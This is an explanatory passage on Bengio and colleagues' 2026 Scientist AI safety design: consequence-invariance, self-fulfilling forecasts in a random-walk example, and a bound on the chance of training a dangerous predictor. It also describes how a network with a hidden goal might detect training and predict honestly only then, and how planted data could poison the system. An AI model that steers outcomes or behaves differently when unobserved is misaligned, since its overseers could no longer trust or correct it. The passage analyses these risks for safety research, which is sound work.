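The third line holds because shuffles preserve the prior. The proof doesn't require representative data or a sensible prior. A predictor that answers 0.5 to everything is also invariant, so invariance doesn't make a predictor accurate.

### A random walk that obeys its forecast

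To show which kinds of steering the symmetry excludes, Bengio and colleagues use a number z that starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at every step. The system releases a forecast q that the next step will be up, and the true chance of a step up is then q, except that it never falls below 1/4 or rises above 3/4. (The paper's formula has its inequality the wrong way round, which would make the chance 1 − q.)

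Every forecast from 0.25 to 0.75 comes true, so the Predictor could steer z without being wrong. To bring z to 5, it could forecast 0.75 whenever z is below 5 and 0.25 whenever z is above 5. Starting from 0, z would reach 5 after 10 steps on average and then stay near 5.

Now consider the shuffle that swaps up and down in every future. It preserves the prior because the noise behind each step is symmetric and because, in this example, the prior treats a released forecast of q as exactly as likely as one of 1 − q. The shuffle turns z into −z, so an invariant predictor must satisfy

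Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z)

If the predictor pushes z upward at 3, it has to push equally hard downward at −3, and at 0 it can't push at all. Three ways of steering give these forecasts:

| Aim | z = −7 | z = −3 | z = 0 | z = 3 | z = 7 | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | No |
| Stay at 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Reach 5 or −5, whichever is nearer | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Yes |

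A predictor that steers z toward 0 meets the symmetry condition, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged. If z measured how far an exchange rate had moved from today's value, a predictor that held the rate at today's value would meet the condition. The symmetry forbids the predictor from favouring an outcome over its mirror image, but it doesn't forbid all steering.

Invariance rules out more predictors when the world has more symmetries. In a variant, the positions form a ring, and a random draw after deployment decides where z starts. Shuffles can then move any position to any other, so an invariant predictor has to give the same forecast at every position and can't drive z to a particular one. Bengio and colleagues warn that this protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and on whether the Predictor's questions can express them, but they don't analyze either condition.

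The requirement applies to training, so it limits how likely training is to produce certain predictors but doesn't rule out any individual predictor. Suppose the ring has 12 positions and the random starting networks are as symmetric as the training. Training is then as likely to produce a predictor that steers to position 3 as one that steers to any other position, so the chance of getting one that steers to position 3 is at most 1/12. This argument alone doesn't show that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that steers *somewhere*.

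### More than a fixed dataset

The Predictor can't change the examples in a fixed dataset, but engineers can still score its answers in a way that favours some outcomes. Fornasiere and colleagues, for example, regard the classifier with double weight on one class as having a preference. Suppose the engineers train on a fixed file of fair tosses between A and B but count every A twice. The expected loss for a forecast q of A is −log q − ½ log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 2/3. A forecast of 0.6 has a loss of 0.97 and its mirror image, 0.4, has a loss of 1.17, so the objective isn't invariant.

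The recommender that learned from last year's click log also had fixed data, but its training ranked policies by the clicks they were likely to produce. The engineers' rule forbids ranking by predicted consequences as well as by real ones. Fornasiere and colleagues set a broader condition, that the Predictor and every update to it be the same under any utility function over the effects of its predictions. They say this rules out training for anticipated future performance, as happens when a system plans with a model of the world.

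The symmetry can fail even if nobody refers to consequences. Suppose training includes twice as many questions about whether A will get the hospital as about whether B will. A predictor that answers 0.6 about A and 0.5 about B then has twice the average squared error of one that answers 0.5 about A and 0.6 about B. Bengio and colleagues therefore require shuffled versions of a question to appear equally often in training. A network might also learn one town's name faster than the other's, which would break the symmetry of the training process without any signal about hospitals.

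An objective can also break the engineers' rule and still pass the test of swapping up and down. A bonus for keeping z near 0 does this, and only some other shuffle could reveal the violation. Bengio and colleagues argue informally that an objective can't be invariant if it scores one of two equally accurate predictors higher because of the future that predictor brings about. Swapping the two futures would reverse the ranking, whereas invariance requires the scores to stay the same. Their argument covers one standard kind of violation, and they leave the exact relationship between the rule and the symmetry to future work.

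They also propose a way to build the objective:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

Q_past contains the Predictor's explanations of the data, such as whether a bank was solvent last month. Q_future contains its forecasts, including forecasts of what its own answers would cause. The stop-gradient, sg, prevents training from reducing the loss on forecasts by changing the explanations of the past to make the future easier to predict. The explanations therefore have to fit the data, and the forecasts have to follow from the explanations. The design assumes that the same causal laws hold in the past and the future.

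Bengio and colleagues think this construction satisfies the engineers' rule but have not worked out whether it also satisfies the symmetry. It may not, because a stop-gradient blocks one path for a signal, while the symmetry concerns every update, including how quickly the network learns from the data.

### What the bound on dangerous predictors assumes

Bengio and colleagues use consequence-invariance to argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The designers name a harmful event H. A predictor is dangerous if releasing the answers that pass the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit compared with never answering. (The log-odds of a probability p are log[p/(1 − p)], so going from 0.01 to 0.02 adds about 0.7.) The guardrail relies on Q's own estimates of harm, so a dangerous predictor has to underestimate harm often or badly enough for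 harmful answers to get through.

The theorem groups predictors into bands with roughly equal loss. At every step of training,

Pr(dangerous) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share in any band. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

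The proof only has to add up the bands, so the hard part is showing that R and C are small. Consequence-invariance is part of the argument that C should be small, not a premise of the theorem. Training that gets no signal about consequences doesn't directly favor the dangerous predictors in a band. It could still favor them by accident if danger happened to correlate with something that does affect the updates, such as the size of the gradients.

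To illustrate R, the paper describes a chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users, but only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. That number depends entirely on independence, which the theorem doesn't assume, and Bengio and colleagues present it only as an illustration. If one predictor in 100 has learned that encouragement is always harmless, that mistake could produce all 10,000 errors, and the share would be 1 in 100. Errors in real networks can be strongly linked, since the OpenAI team that studied emergent misalignment found one internal feature that affected misbehaviour across many topics.

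R also seems hard to measure in the low-loss bands, which matter most, because it concerns untrained networks that match a finished predictor's low loss by luck, and such networks are rare. Bengio and colleagues suggest that methods from statistical physics for sampling rare states might help.

The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or harm that a single wrong answer could cause. It measures danger by the posterior's probabilities rather than by actual outcomes, so it doesn't count hazards for which the data contain no evidence. It assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, and it covers only one Predictor, not several that interact.

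The paper also has a simpler result that doesn't require C to be small. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the deployed system becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. This result assumes that training converges and that the guarded posterior is safe over a whole series of answers. It doesn't protect against a dangerous predictor that appears before training converges.

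### Goals that arise inside the network

Training might produce a network that pursues goals even though no update rewards it for consequences. In the discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one participant objects that the post's examples start with an agent locked in a box and told to predict, whereas engineers normally fit a model to past observations and then extrapolate. The reply, paraphrasing the post, is that the model that best predicts the data is itself likely to be a consequentialist (a system that chooses actions by their results), because consequentialists are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

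Bengio argued in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small fraction of possible predictors. Training doesn't pick predictors at random, so the 2026 paper refines this argument. It claims that a network with a hidden goal would have to misjudge harm in a coordinated way, which raises its loss, and that nothing in training rewards that particular pattern of errors. The paper requires a minimum share of the training questions to be about safety so that training penalizes these errors.

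The Predictor also uses plain-language explanations, which people can inspect for signs of a hidden agent. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might encode beliefs that its explanations can't express. Their reply is therefore stronger against a goal that requires many visible lies than against one that a few well-placed errors could advance.

LawZero researchers have also reported that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect tampering with their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. One kind they tested imitates dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random. They discuss whether detecting it could let a model recognize that it is in training. A network with a hidden goal could use such a signal to predict honestly only while its answers affected its parameters.

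### Data shaped by people and earlier predictors

The Predictor's answers may change the world, and engineers may later train a new version on records of that world. Bengio and colleagues allow this as long as the new records enter a separate training run as ordinary observations. If a forecast caused a bank run, the next dataset will record it, and the next Predictor should learn from it.

The data then depend on an earlier predictor, but no update in either training run rewards that predictor for having changed them. The formal symmetry doesn't restrict this loop, because the bank run has already happened when the second training run begins, and every shuffle leaves it unchanged. Predictors would again get credit for their influence if a company compared several lines of them over the years and kept the one whose forecasts had turned out best.

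People also decide what goes into the dataset. The posterior is invariant for any dataset, including one someone chose so that an honest reader of it would give harmful answers. Bengio and colleagues assume nobody has done this, and think it would be hard to do and unlikely to happen by accident. Recording claims as claims helps, because a planted document is then evidence only that someone wrote it. This protection fails if an attacker controls the program that sorts facts from claims.

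The prior matters just as much. In the random walk, swapping up and down preserved the prior only because the prior was symmetric about the forecasts the system would release. If the prior had instead assigned probability 1 to the system releasing the forecasts that bring z to 5, the posterior would give those same forecasts, and they would come true. The posterior would still count as invariant, because the swap would no longer preserve the prior. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and say that any definition the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior in this way. They recommend a broad prior that favours simple causal models, but a simple model can still favour one outcome over another.

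*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* makes a related objection to an earlier safety bound by Bengio and others, which assumes that the true model of the world is among those the system considers. According to the critique, checking this assumption would take the same kind of knowledge that the guarantee was meant to make unnecessary. The 2026 paper makes the same assumption in its argument for accuracy. Its safety bound avoids the assumption only by measuring danger with the posterior.

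### Testing and outside criticism

Querying a predictor is not enough to establish invariance, because a tester can catch a violation only by finding a shuffle that preserves the prior and moves the relevant events. For real events, such shuffles may be very complicated. Bengio and colleagues hope that engineers can instead build an objective that is invariant by design. They admit that the requirement is strong and that they may eventually want to relax it.

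Researchers could test the bound by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Researchers could also test how well gradients or other quantities available to training predict which predictors are dangerous. Accurate predictions would suggest that C is large.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out an earlier version of Scientist AI. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system can't learn what causes what without acting, because the same correlations can fit several causal stories. A commenter answers that causes generally come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The dataset can also include experiments other people have run, so the Predictor can learn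 from interventions without making any. It would still be at a disadvantage if nobody had run the decisive experiment yet.

The same critique points out that someone could ask how to cure cancer and get a plan that involves building an AI agent. Consequence-invariance removes a reason for the Predictor to slant its answer, but it doesn't prevent this, because a true answer can also lead people to do something dangerous. Only the guardrail can block such an answer, and only if the designers included that danger in H.

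### No trained Predictor yet

The 2026 paper reports no trained system. It lists requirements for the program that separates facts from claims but gives no finished algorithm, and it doesn't test whether current training methods can meet the other requirements. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says the team proposes experiments to test those assumptions. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

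Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that he was also extending the design to agents. One could have the Predictor estimate how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal safely, then choose actions based on those estimates. He said that similar mathematics could give such an agent the same kind of guarantee. Wiblin notes in his introduction that critics doubt the approach would be so solid in practice, or ready before other systems have moved too far ahead. The 2026 bound doesn't cover this kind of agent, which would choose actions for their effects on the world.
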